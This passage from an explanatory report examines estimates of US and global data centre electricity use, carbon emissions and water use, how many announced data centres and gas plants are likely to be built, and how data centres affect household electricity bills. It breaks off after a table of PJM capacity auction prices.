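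Two other global estimates cover 2025. The United Nations University estimates 448 TWh, rising to 935 TWh by 2030, according to PBS. The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, estimates at least 485 TWh, including 247 TWh in the United States and 86 TWh in Europe. It equates its total with about 4% of the world's electricity. That share is almost certainly too high, because the United Nations University expects 935 TWh to be just under 3% in 2030.

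### Adding up the sites

A team led by Harvard University tried to estimate the energy use and carbon emissions of the largest American data centres one by one. Its study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026, after two public drafts. The June draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), describes the method in detail.

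The team obtained a list of 675 hyperscale data centres from Baxtel, a commercial directory. It matched the addresses to building outlines and checked aerial or satellite images of each building for features such as electrical equipment and neighbouring buildings of similar size. This left 403 sites in operation between May 2024 and April 2025. Baxtel had power capacity figures for 397 of them. The team used a statistical model to estimate capacity for the other six from floor area, climate and grid region. Leaving those six out changes the total by about 1%.

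The electricity calculation is then short:

- Annual consumption = capacity × 8,760 hours × load factor

The *load factor* is the average share of its capacity that a site draws over the year. The team had no meter readings, so it applied the same load factor to every site and repeated the calculation with four values. The total is 68 TWh at 0.48, 82 TWh at the central value of 0.58, and 99 TWh at 0.70. The central estimate is about 1.8% of US electricity.

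A reader can check whether this total is plausible by working out the average site:

- 82,000,000 MWh ÷ 403 sites = about 203,500 MWh per site
- 203,500 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = **about 23 MW**

The average capacity in the dataset is 39.9 MW, and 58% of that is also 23 MW. The two results have to agree because the team calculated the total from those same capacities, so comparing them can reveal a unit error but not a wrong load factor. One building at the Abilene campus has 103 MW of IT power alone, so the average "hyperscale" site in the Harvard study is much smaller than the new AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks.

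The Harvard total is less than half of Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh mainly because it leaves out smaller data centres and 272 of the 675 sites on the original list. Guidi and colleagues estimate from IEA figures that all US hyperscale sites used about 120 TWh in 2024. The remaining 403 sites account for 68% of that estimate in the central case, or 56% to 82% with the other load factors.

Electricity sales also suggest that the study misses much of the electricity data centres use. *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026), a Grist article published by Fortune, compares the study's results with utilities' sales. In Oregon, the study's sites used the equivalent of 18.6% of the electricity sold in 2024, while a report for the state put data centres at about 23% of consumption in 2025. In Virginia, the study's sites used the equivalent of 15.5% of sales, but Dominion Energy, the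 state's largest utility, estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity it sold there in 2025. The comparison is loose because Dominion's figure covers only its own customers, includes smaller data centres and is for a later period. A Senate bill would have the Energy Information Administration measure data centres' consumption directly.

Outsiders can only partly check the work behind *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026). Dominici says anyone can check it because the team's code is public, but a data use agreement prevents the team from releasing the names and locations of the sites. Outsiders can run the code on synthetic sites and see totals for states and grid regions, but they cannot look up a nearby data centre and correct its capacity.

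### Why Harvard's emissions estimate fell by half

The electricity estimate changed modestly between the first draft and the published study, but the emissions estimate fell by half. The first draft is *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (February 2026). The carbon intensity below for the published version comes from EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026).

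| | February 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Published, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 93.7 TWh | 82 TWh | 82 TWh |
| Share of US electricity | 2.10% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| CO2 | Over 52 million tonnes | 45 million tonnes | 25.7 million tonnes |
| CO2 per kilowatt-hour | About 561 g | 545 g | 314 g |
| Compared with the US average | 52% above | 48% above | 10% below |

The first revision concerned the load factor. In February the team used 0.663, which it took from research on servers. In that research, a hyperscale server ran at full power for 48.8% of the time and drew 34.2% of full power for the rest:

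- 0.488 + (0.512 × 0.342) = 0.663

The team had multiplied a figure for servers by the capacity of whole buildings. Engineers size a building's electrical system for the hottest day of the year, with a safety margin and often with room for more servers, so the building uses a smaller share of its capacity on average than its servers do. The new value of 0.58 came from modelling by Alex Newkirk, who also co-wrote the Berkeley Lab reports, and colleagues. It cut the electricity estimate by an eighth and the emissions estimate to about 46 million tonnes. Newer government data on power plants then lowered the emissions estimate by about another million tonnes.

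Guidi and colleagues tested the 0.58 with a separate calculation based on typical PUEs in different climates, and got 0.59. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the calculation assumes a 30% safety margin and uses measured rather than rated server power. Other reasonable choices give values up to 0.71, which would bring the total to about 100 TWh. The range from 68 to 99 TWh therefore summarizes the study better than 82 TWh.

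The second revision lowered estimated emissions from 45 to 25.7 million tonnes but kept electricity use at 82 TWh and left the fuel mix unchanged. In both versions, fossil fuels supply about 54% of the electricity, with natural gas supplying 38% and coal 15%. The drop must therefore come from a lower figure for emissions per kilowatt-hour.

The June draft's figure for PJM, the grid region that includes most of Virginia, suggests what happened. Coal supplied 13.8% of the region's electricity and gas 45.5%. A coal plant typically emits about 1,000 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and a gas plant about 400, while nuclear, wind and hydropower emit almost none during operation:

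- Average over all electricity: (0.138 × 1,000) + (0.455 × 400) = 320 g
- Average over the 60% from fossil fuels alone: 320 ÷ 0.60 = 533 g

The June draft gives 535 g for PJM, which matches the average for fossil fuels alone. In one place it labels the region's rate "combustion", meaning that it covers only plants that burn fuel. The draft seems to have applied this rate to all the electricity, including nuclear and renewable power, and the published study seems to have corrected this. The same calculation with the national fuel mix gives about 305 g, close to the published 314 g.

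According to the June draft, 90% of the sites' electricity demand was in grid regions dirtier than the national average. After the correction, Dominici puts the share at about a quarter, which no longer supports the claim that data centres use unusually dirty electricity. Brownstein (2026) correctly says in Harvard's press release, *Hyperscale data centers’ energy consumption, carbon emissions newly estimated by researchers*, that fossil fuels supply most of these sites' power (54%), but electricity can be mostly fossil-fuelled and still slightly cleaner than the US average.

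### Which power plants should a data centre answer for?

Electricity from all the plants on a grid mixes in the wires, so researchers can't trace a data centre's supply to a particular plant and need a rule for assigning it. Guidi and colleagues divide the country into regions, each with a single operator that balances supply and demand. If a plant generates 10% of a region's electricity, they assign it 10% of the consumption of every data centre there.

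The rule ignores contracts for clean electricity. A company may pay for a wind farm that generates as much electricity in a year as its data centre uses, and then report very low emissions. An estimate that ignores the contract can be far higher for the same data centre, even if neither figure contains an arithmetic error. The Harvard team counts such contracts only if someone can verify that generation and consumption match over time. The Öko-Institut likewise ignores green certificates. Its estimate for all the world's data centres in 2025 is at least 170 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. The United Nations University's estimate is 189 million tonnes, or about 420 grams per kilowatt-hour.

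Regional averages are also a poor guide to the emissions a new data centre will add. A region with plenty of hydropower has a low average carbon intensity, but rainfall limits how much hydropower it can generate. The extra electricity may have to come from a gas plant that would otherwise have run less. A *marginal* estimate tries to identify the plants that respond to new demand. Guidi and colleagues say that decisions on where to build should rest on such estimates, which they leave to future research. Dominici nevertheless uses the averages to argue that location shapes a data centre's climate impact "almost as much as what it does", giving the example that a unit of electricity in Wyoming carries more than twice the carbon of one in Oregon. That comparison fairly describes the existing supply, but it does not establish that moving a project from Wyoming to Oregon would halve emissions.

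The plant data cover generators that supply the grid, so the method can miss power generated on site, or "behind the meter". This problem will grow if developers build the gas plants they have planned for their own sites. The method also uses annual averages, but cooling raises a site's demand on hot afternoons, when the mix of power plants supplying the grid may be quite different from the average.

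### Gigawatts are not terawatt-hours

In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a slide presentation on the earlier Berkeley Lab study, Smith (2025) warned that the laboratory mainly reports consumption, while the industry tends to talk about capacity. Treating capacity as consumption exaggerates how much electricity data centres use.

S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives an estimate by its research group 451 Research that grid power supplied to US data centres reached about 64.4 GW in 2025. If they had drawn that much all year, they would have used:

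- 64.4 GW × 8,760 hours = 564,144 GWh, or **about 564 TWh**

451 Research's figure is nearly three times Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2024 and more than twice the Öko-Institut's for the United States in 2025. Part of the gap comes from cryptocurrency mining, which 451 Research includes and Berkeley Lab does not. Most of the gap probably comes from spare capacity, equipment that runs below its maximum and new buildings that are still filling up with servers.

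The Virginia figures show more clearly that 451 Research's gigawatts cannot be an average draw. The firm forecasts that data centre demand there will rise 27.7% to 16.6 GW in 2026, which implies about 13 GW in 2025. An average draw of that size would use 114 TWh over a year. The Harvard team's figure of 21 TWh for Virginia's data centres is 15.5% of the state's electricity sales, so total sales are about 135 TWh. At 114 TWh, data centres would be using 84% of that total. Dominion puts them at 28% of its own sales.

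In June 2025, 451 Research forecast 117.1 GW of demand in 2030. By April 2026, it had raised that forecast to 183.2 GW. Drawing 183.2 GW continuously for a year would use about 1,605 TWh, almost two and a half times Berkeley Lab's reference case. Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours requires a load factor, but dividing one organisation's terawatt-hours by another's gigawatts gives an unreliable one, because the two figures rarely cover the same buildings.

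### Water taken and water lost

Estimates of water use have all the uncertainties of the electricity estimates, plus several of their own. The most basic is whether a figure refers to withdrawal or consumption. *Withdrawal* is all the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. *Consumption* is the part of that water that does not return to a local source, usually because it has evaporated.

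A cooling tower both withdraws and consumes water. As water evaporates, minerals build up in the rest, so the operator regularly drains some of it and refills the tower. If a tower takes in four litres, evaporates three and sends one to the sewer, its withdrawal is a third higher than its consumption. The gap can be far larger at a power plant that pumps river water through its condensers once and returns nearly all of it. Two accurate reports on the same data centre can therefore differ widely if one counts withdrawal and the other counts consumption.

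The heat a data centre produces limits how much water its cooling can evaporate. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would lose about 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour of electricity it used. The site in the earlier worked example, with 100 MW of IT power and 735,840 MWh a year, could lose anywhere from almost no water with dry cooling to about 1.1 billion litres a year if it relied entirely on evaporation.

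Generating a data centre's electricity can consume more water than the data centre uses on site. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes a forthcoming paper by Guidi and Dominici on 472 large US data centres. They estimate that these centres account for about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it for generating electricity.

If these 472 sites use as much electricity on average as the 403 in the emissions study, together they consume about 96 TWh a year. They would then use about 0.8 litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, and the power plants supplying them would use about 2.3 litres. The cooling figure is roughly half the physical limit, which makes sense if some sites evaporate water all year and others do so only in hot weather or not at all.

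Both numbers matter when a developer offers to save water with dry cooling. Suppose the 100 MW site had been evaporating 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, or about 736 million litres a year, and dry cooling raised its PUE from 1.2 to 1.3. The site would need another 61,320 MWh of electricity a year, and generating it would use about 141 million litres of water. Power plants were already using about 1,692 million litres a year to supply the site, so total water use would fall by only about a quarter, from 2.4 billion litres to 1.8 billion. Almost all of the remaining use would be at power plants, which may be hundreds of kilometres away.

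The published totals are hard to compare because each covers something different:

- Guidi and Dominici's 300 billion litres covers cooling and electricity for 472 large US sites of all types.
- Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, project 731 to 1,125 billion litres a year for US servers that run AI, as companies install more of them between 2024 and 2030.
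- The United Nations University estimates 4,500 billion litres for all the world's data centres in 2025, but only for producing their electricity. PBS notes that the study leaves out cooling water.

The last estimate implies about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, over four times the rate for power plants in the Harvard figures. Hydropower could explain much of the difference. Reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss to attribute to electricity, since a reservoir may also supply farms and towns or prevent floods. Changing the share attributed to electricity can alter a national or global total far more than any improvement in cooling.

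### Why a national total says little about one watershed

Water is a more local resource than electricity. A grid can bring power from several states away, but a town short of water can seldom draw on a river in another region. The Salata Institute makes a similar distinction: cooling puts pressure on supplies near the data centre, especially in dry areas, while the water for electricity is used elsewhere. A combined total doesn't show how much water is used for cooling, which matters most to neighbours.

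The 472 sites use about 75 billion litres of water a year for cooling, an average of about 160 million litres each. Few sites are likely to be near that average, because one with evaporative towers may use many times as much as one with dry coolers. Annual totals also don't show seasonal peaks. Evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when rivers are often low and households are watering their gardens, so a utility needs to know peak daily use as well as the annual total.

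A data centre's local effect can be large even when its share of a national estimate is small. A study estimated what a hypothetical data centre would use in Banning, a small city in southern California. A public agency's board had requested the estimate, although no developer had proposed a data centre in the area. EconoTimes reports that it would use 419 acre-feet of water a year (about 517 million litres). That is less than 0.2% of Guidi and Dominici's national total, but about 5% of Banning's water consumption. The data centre would also use six times as much electricity as the whole city.

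## How many of the announced data centres and power plants will be built?

Forecasts of electricity use depend on how many planned data centres and power plants developers finish. Only a small share of the planned capacity is under construction. For example, builders have started on about 9% of the US gas-fired capacity planned for data centres. Some of the projects not yet started will open late or smaller than planned, and some will never open. Trackers can usually tell how far a project has got, but they have little evidence on how many early-stage projects get built.

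### From announcement to operation

A large data centre goes through roughly these steps, though the order varies:

1. The developer announces the project, sometimes before it has a customer or finance.
2. It secures land by buying it, leasing it or obtaining an exclusive right to it.
3. It arranges power from the grid or from generators on the site.
4. It obtains building permits, and air permits for any generators.
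5. It orders transformers and other equipment, much of which takes over a year to arrive, and builds.
6. The utility or on-site plant starts supplying power ("energises" the site), and the operator starts the servers.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the industry. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, they consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, power and permits. They say a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects.

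A company can announce a project without any of this. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase planned for early 2026. The company was still looking for developers and customers at the time. A year later, Knuhtsen and colleagues had found no further news of the project.

Trackers convert these steps into status categories. Global Energy Monitor's *GOGPT Brief 2024 Methodology* uses three for gas plants in development:

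- *Announced*: someone has publicly reported the project, but the developer has not yet applied for permits or sought land, materials or finance.
- *Pre-construction*: the developer is actively seeking approvals, land rights or finance.
- *Construction*: workers have begun installing equipment. Clearing land and building roads do not count.

Global Energy Monitor also classes projects as "shelved" if the developer has suspended them or they have shown no progress for at least two years. A plant can therefore stay in the pipeline for two years after its developer abandons it without saying so.

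### One state, several totals

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sorts requests from large electricity users by how far they have advanced through its technical studies. The requests came to 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By April, ERCOT (2026) had 445.8 GW:

| Status | Gigawatts | Share of total |
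|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energise but not operating | 3.2 | 1% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1% |

The last row slightly understates what developers have built. ERCOT measures operating projects by the most power each has ever drawn, so a 500 MW site that has never drawn more than 100 MW counts as 100 MW.

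By 28 July, the requests had reached 498 GW. ERCOT was preparing its first "batch study", which assesses many projects together and allocates power to each, year by year, according to what the grid can carry. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, reported that about 205 GW was eligible for the study. Another 274 GW had no qualifying earlier study, and ERCOT had removed 20 GW because the developers missed a deadline for technical data. Of the 205 GW, only 65 GW clearly qualified as "base load", the category for projects that engineers had already studied fully.

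Someone describing demand from large users in Texas could therefore quote 498, 205, 65 or about 6 GW, and each figure would be correct for some set of projects. Even the 65 GW is uncertain. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* points out that a place in the study does not guarantee that a project will get power or be built.

National totals can also combine data centres at different stages of development. Cleanview's *Free Data Center Tracker Tool* displays a total capacity of 461,477 MW for 3,739 US data centres, but only 1,333 of them are operating.

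### Speculative requests for power

A grid connection can take years, and developers may not know which utility can supply them first, so they can apply to several and build wherever they get the best offer. Michael Thomas, Cleanview's chief executive, calls the surplus applications "phantom projects", as quoted by the American Public Power Association, a trade body for utilities.

Suppose a developer needs 500 MW for one data centre and applies to three utilities. If each utility includes the request in its forecast, the three forecasts together include 1,500 MW of demand, at least 1,000 MW of which will never exist. A utility that sees only its own application cannot detect the duplication.

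Tighter rules in Ohio show how much of a queue can disappear when developers have to commit money. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped accepting new data centre connections in 2023 because its grid was short of capacity. By the summer of 2025, it had enquiries from 50 customers for 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. State regulators approved new terms that July. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* lists the main conditions for data centres above 25 MW:

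- a fee for a study of the connection
- a 12-year contract, with minimum charges that rise over the first four years
- a penalty of three years' payments for leaving early
- collateral worth half the minimum charges, unless the customer has very good credit.

Developers requested studies for 13,023 MW at 36 sites. They then signed contracts with AEP for 5,642 MW, 81% less than the original 30 GW.

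The utility's forecast fell as well. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation to the regional grid operator PJM, included 11.1 GW for these projects, which was the 13.0 GW of study requests reduced by 15% to reflect the new terms. In February 2026, AEP told regulators that the lower, contracted amount would now go into PJM's transmission planning. With the same 15% reduction, the contracts come to about 4.8 GW, less than half the earlier forecast.

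AEP Ohio still has 17,861 MW of demand growth under contract, including 12,219 MW that developers signed for before the new terms took effect. Peak demand from all the utility's Ohio customers has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes AEP's account of the fall and says the utility's figures were inflated from the beginning, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If the figures were inflated, the 81% drop mostly reflects how loosely AEP counted at first. The starting point is uncertain, since AEP's own presentation to PJM put the queue at 38 GW. The association is also challenging the terms in the Ohio Supreme Court, as WOWO, a local broadcaster, reports. Some developers with serious plans may have left because of those terms, since technology companies had asked for shorter contracts.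 The signed total is good evidence of what developers will pay for, but it does not prove that all the missing projects were speculative.

Tighter rules have not reduced the numbers everywhere. Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires developers to show that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study. Knuhtsen and colleagues say speculative applications then began to slow. Yet according to Utility Dive, the utility AEP Texas reported that requests meeting the law's conditions and backed by letters of agreement had risen from 13 GW to 36 GW since the previous autumn. The fee is tiny for a project that could cost tens of billions of dollars, so it probably deters far fewer developers than Ohio's 12-year contracts do.

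Texas had already produced a forecast with few such filters. In April 2026, ERCOT projected that demand would reach 367.8 GW by 2032, based on what utilities had reported. The state's record is 85.5 GW. Few people found the forecast credible, and ERCOT proposed two ways to adjust it. The first was to measure what share of the computing sites due by March 2026 had started drawing power, and apply that share to future projects. The second was to use the projects in the batch study. On 18 June, the state's utility regulator chose the second method and told ERCOT to count only base load. Based on the July figures, that would be 65 to 90 GW of large users, depending on how ERCOT classifies another 25 GW.

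The revised forecast was then delayed. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that Texas's governor ordered a pause and an audit of about 300 projects, and that ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by 10 December. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) recommended waiting for the audited figures because they would make the forecast more accurate.

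### Data centres due in 2026

Sightline Climate compares developers' announced dates with signs of construction. Its February 2026 report covered 777 data centres announced worldwide since 2024, each above 50 MW and together totalling 190 GW. About 140 of the projects, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. About 5 GW of that capacity was under construction. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, as Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* also reported. Developers had not disclosed how a quarter of the 140 projects would get power, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed*.

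Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the 16 GW not to open by the end of the year, which is surprisingly optimistic given its own data. For the other 8 to 11 GW to open on time, at least 3 GW would have to come from projects with no visible construction in February. At normal building speeds, those projects would open in 2027 or later.

Sightline found more late projects than cancelled ones. About a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, and in February it knew of only nine cancellations. A delay can also look worse than it is. In March 2025, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of the year. About 25 MW was running by mid-December, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW was complete in January or February. DataOne missed its target badly but still built faster than most of the industry. But developers rarely announce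 that they have given up on a project. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports a Sightline analyst's view that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project has been abandoned.

By April, Sightline had figures for 2027, which CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reports second-hand. Developers had announced 21.5 GW for that year and had 6.3 GW under construction. That 29% share is close to the one for 2026 but less worrying, because these developers had an extra year to start.

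Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article on 1 April, and within days other outlets were reporting that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's list is incomplete. They say the two largest hyperscale companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, not counting what other developers were building for them. They also object that Sightline takes unrealistic opening dates at face value. For instance, a campus called Data City was supposed to have 300 MW running in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress.

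Trackers can also assign the wrong amount of capacity to a date. The developer Cloudburst planned a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, but only 50 MW of it was due in 2026. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public estimates put the whole 1.2 GW in that year. If the first building were late, a tracker using such an estimate would overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24.

The first objection is plausible. Developers had 2,882 MW under construction around Atlanta in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's article *CBRE*, which covers a market report by the property firm CBRE. Some of that capacity may open after 2026, so the figure is not directly comparable with Sightline's 5 GW, but it would be odd for one metropolitan area to have more than half as much construction as Sightline found worldwide.

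Knuhtsen and colleagues also cite the stability of their forecast at SemiAnalysis. Over six months, their estimate of what hyperscale companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with the data centres that opened. Outsiders also cannot check most of SemiAnalysis's entries, and the firm competes with Sightline.

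Neither Sightline nor SemiAnalysis expects most of the projects with no construction to open in 2026. Whether these projects count as late depends on whose schedule is used. Sightline calls them late because it uses the developer's date, while SemiAnalysis had already placed them in 2028 or later.

### Gas plants for data centres

Power plants have a similar gap between proposals and construction. In August 2026, Martos reported that the United States had 378 GW of gas-fired capacity in development, and that 189 GW of it was meant to power data centres directly. Subtracting the capacity under construction gives a very different picture:

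| Gigawatts | For data centres | Other plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 17 | 35 | 52 |
| Announced or pre-construction | 172 | 154 | 326 |
| Total in development | 189 | 189 | 378 |
| Share under construction | 9% | 19% | 14% |

The plants for data centres are probably at an earlier stage on average because so many of the proposals are new, with the total for data centres nearly doubling in six months. More than half of these projects have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, which is a serious gap because turbine makers have order backlogs of several years. Nearly a quarter have no start year. Martos considers it "nearly impossible" to tell which proposals have a real chance of being built.

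Part of the growth may come from a broader definition. Martos (2026), in *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world*, described the January total as plants that would power data centres on site, independently of the public grid. The August total also includes plants "dedicated" to data centres in some other way, which the January count may have left out. Neither definition covers a plant that a utility builds for all its customers, even if data centres create the need for it. The 189 GW total therefore leaves out some of the gas capacity that data centres might require, and it is also a poor forecast of how much developers will build for them.

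Cleanview looked for behind-the-meter power equipment in permits and company filings, then checked each site on satellite images. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* found 59 US data centres that planned about 90 GW of their own generation as of mid-2026, up from 46 sites and 56 GW in the first edition. Only 2.2% of the capacity was operating and 1.2% was under construction. Another 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% was announced or in early planning.

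These percentages imply that about 1 GW was under construction, compared with Global Energy Monitor's 17 GW. Cleanview counts only generation at the site, while Global Energy Monitor also counts other dedicated plants, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the sixteenfold difference. Cleanview may also require stronger visual evidence before classing a plant as under construction.

Fermi America said on its website that Project Matador, a huge planned campus with its own power plants, was under construction. But satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The company had not signed a tenant, and without one it could not raise the money to build.

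Other plants are already running. The two Colossus sites near Memphis have about 1.5 GW of gas turbines. In Virginia, the developer Vantage has run a data centre entirely on its own turbines since September 2025 because the utility could not connect it for years. Thomas expects about 3 GW to be operating by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. Even the upper figure, which assumes that every project with a signed tenant meets its schedule, is only about 14% of the 90 GW.

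Equipment orders suggest that considerably more could follow. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter power for AI, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. An order is much stronger evidence than a press release because the buyer has committed money, but the equipment still needs a site, an air permit and, in most cases, a gas pipeline.

Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, has had trouble with its air permits and its gas pipeline. Its developer first applied to run two groups of gas turbines and proposed to keep each just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. The state's environment department found that one group could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In April 2026, Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons but still needed gas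 from a new pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

How much of the 189 GW developers will finish depends mainly on the projects not yet under construction. If developers complete everything under construction and a fifth of the rest, they will build about 51 GW. If they complete half of the rest, they will build about 103 GW. There is little history for judging which rate is more likely, because developers announced 92% of the capacity on Cleanview's list after the start of 2025.

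### Should trackers publish projects that may never be built?

Knuhtsen and colleagues leave unlikely projects out of their timelines. They estimate that 311 GW of the requests in Texas are phantom demand, close to the 321 GW for which ERCOT had received no studies. Publishing requests as if they were all future demand can mislead people who have to act on the figures. A utility might build power lines for customers who never arrive, and residents might expect ten data centres in their county when developers intend to build two.

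There is also a good case for publishing early projects, because residents have more influence before a council has voted and a developer has ordered equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues provide some evidence for this, finding that local opposition commonly ends proposals that exist only on paper but rarely stops a project with finance, although it can delay one for months. Some of those paper proposals might have failed without opposition, which is a separate problem for anyone counting cancellations. They also say that developers increasingly withdraw before a vote and try again where they expect less opposition, so people in neighbouring counties have a reason to follow early proposals too.

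Epoch AI lists projects late, so its data is a better guide to the computing capacity that is likely to exist, but residents who rely on it may learn of a project after the important local decisions. The Piedmont Environmental Council lists projects early, which makes its data more useful before a hearing but less suitable for forecasting electricity demand.

Trackers have more reason to leave speculative projects out of totals than out of lists of sites. A resident can use an entry for a doubtful project if it gives the project's status, the capacity of each phase and the date of the latest evidence. A grid planner can use the same list by counting only projects with signed contracts, or by applying a lower success rate to early-stage projects. Trackers create most of the confusion when they add up projects at every stage and publish the total without showing how much is under construction.

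## How do monitors judge whether data centres raise household electricity bills?

A data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, depending on what costs it adds and what share of them it pays. Bills don't show this effect, so monitors estimate what customers would have paid without data centres. PJM is a grid that serves 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Its independent monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the cost of its latest capacity auction to data centres. Yet researchers who compared states found that prices generally rose less where demand grew faster. The two findings concern different parts of the bill and mostly different years.

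### What a household pays for

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | How a data centre can raise it | How a data centre can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity as power plants generate it | Extra demand brings more expensive plants into use | Its owner adds cheap generation beyond the site's needs |
| Capacity | Plants' commitment to be available when demand peaks | Extra peak demand makes these commitments scarcer | It shares the fixed cost of plants the utility needs anyway |
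| Transmission | High-voltage lines | The utility builds new lines and charges everyone for them | It shares the cost of existing lines |
| Local distribution | Poles, wires and transformers in the streets | It needs local upgrades and does not pay for all of them | It pays towards the utility's general costs |

Data centres often have little effect on local distribution costs because the largest sites usually connect straight to high-voltage lines. Energy, capacity and transmission make up nearly all of the wholesale cost of power. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts that cost in PJM at $114.50 per megawatt-hour for the first half of 2026, including $72.68 for energy, $19.61 for capacity and $19.88 for transmission.

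In regions with competitive markets, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the energy price for all of them, so a new user can raise the price for everyone. State regulators set the charges for wires. In states where utilities own their power plants, regulators set the charges for those too. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, give the usual formula:

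- Revenue a utility may collect = (value of its assets × permitted rate of return) + operating expenses

The regulator then divides this sum among households, businesses and other classes of customer. A large new user lowers the average price if serving it costs less per unit than the current average. If serving it costs more and the regulator spreads the cost evenly, everyone's price rises.

### A data centre that stays and one that leaves

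Suppose 100,000 households each pay $600 a year towards a utility's existing grid, or $60 million in total. The utility spends $200 million on new lines for a data centre and recovers the money at $10 million a year over 20 years (ignoring interest and profit). The data centre agrees to pay that $10 million a year, plus $6 million a year towards the existing grid.

- **It stays for 20 years.** Households owe $60 million − $6 million = $54 million a year, or $540 each. Each household saves $60 a year, or $1,200 in total.
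- **It leaves after 5 years.** Households then owe $60 million + $10 million = $70 million a year, or $700 each. Each pays an extra $100 a year for 15 years after saving $60 a year for 5, and ends up $1,200 worse off.

Households break even if the data centre stays for twelve and a half years, when its payments reach $200 million. If it leaves earlier, households lose less when another company takes over the site and its payments.

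Large-user tariffs, special terms that regulators approve for the biggest customers, are meant to prevent such losses. In the example, an exit fee worth three years' payments, like the one in Ohio, would bring in $48 million and cut each household's loss from $1,200 to $720. Collateral covers the fee if the company goes bankrupt. A minimum charge protects households if a data centre stays but uses less electricity than planned. Without one, the site would pay only for what it used. At half the expected use, it would pay $8 million a year, which is less than the $10 million cost of its own lines, so each household would pay $620.

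Even a strict tariff does not protect households from higher capacity prices in a regional market. A family in Ohio can pay more because of a data centre in Virginia, whatever contract that data centre signed with its utility.

### The PJM monitor's estimate

PJM buys capacity at auction, normally three years ahead, and its forecast of peak demand largely determines how much it tries to buy. Each auction covers a year that starts in June. According to State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price for 2024/25 was $28.92 per megawatt-day, the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day. It then rose more than ninefold in a single auction:

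| Year of delivery | Data centre demand in the forecast | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | $329.17 (capped) |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | $333.44 (capped) |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | $325.00 (capped) |

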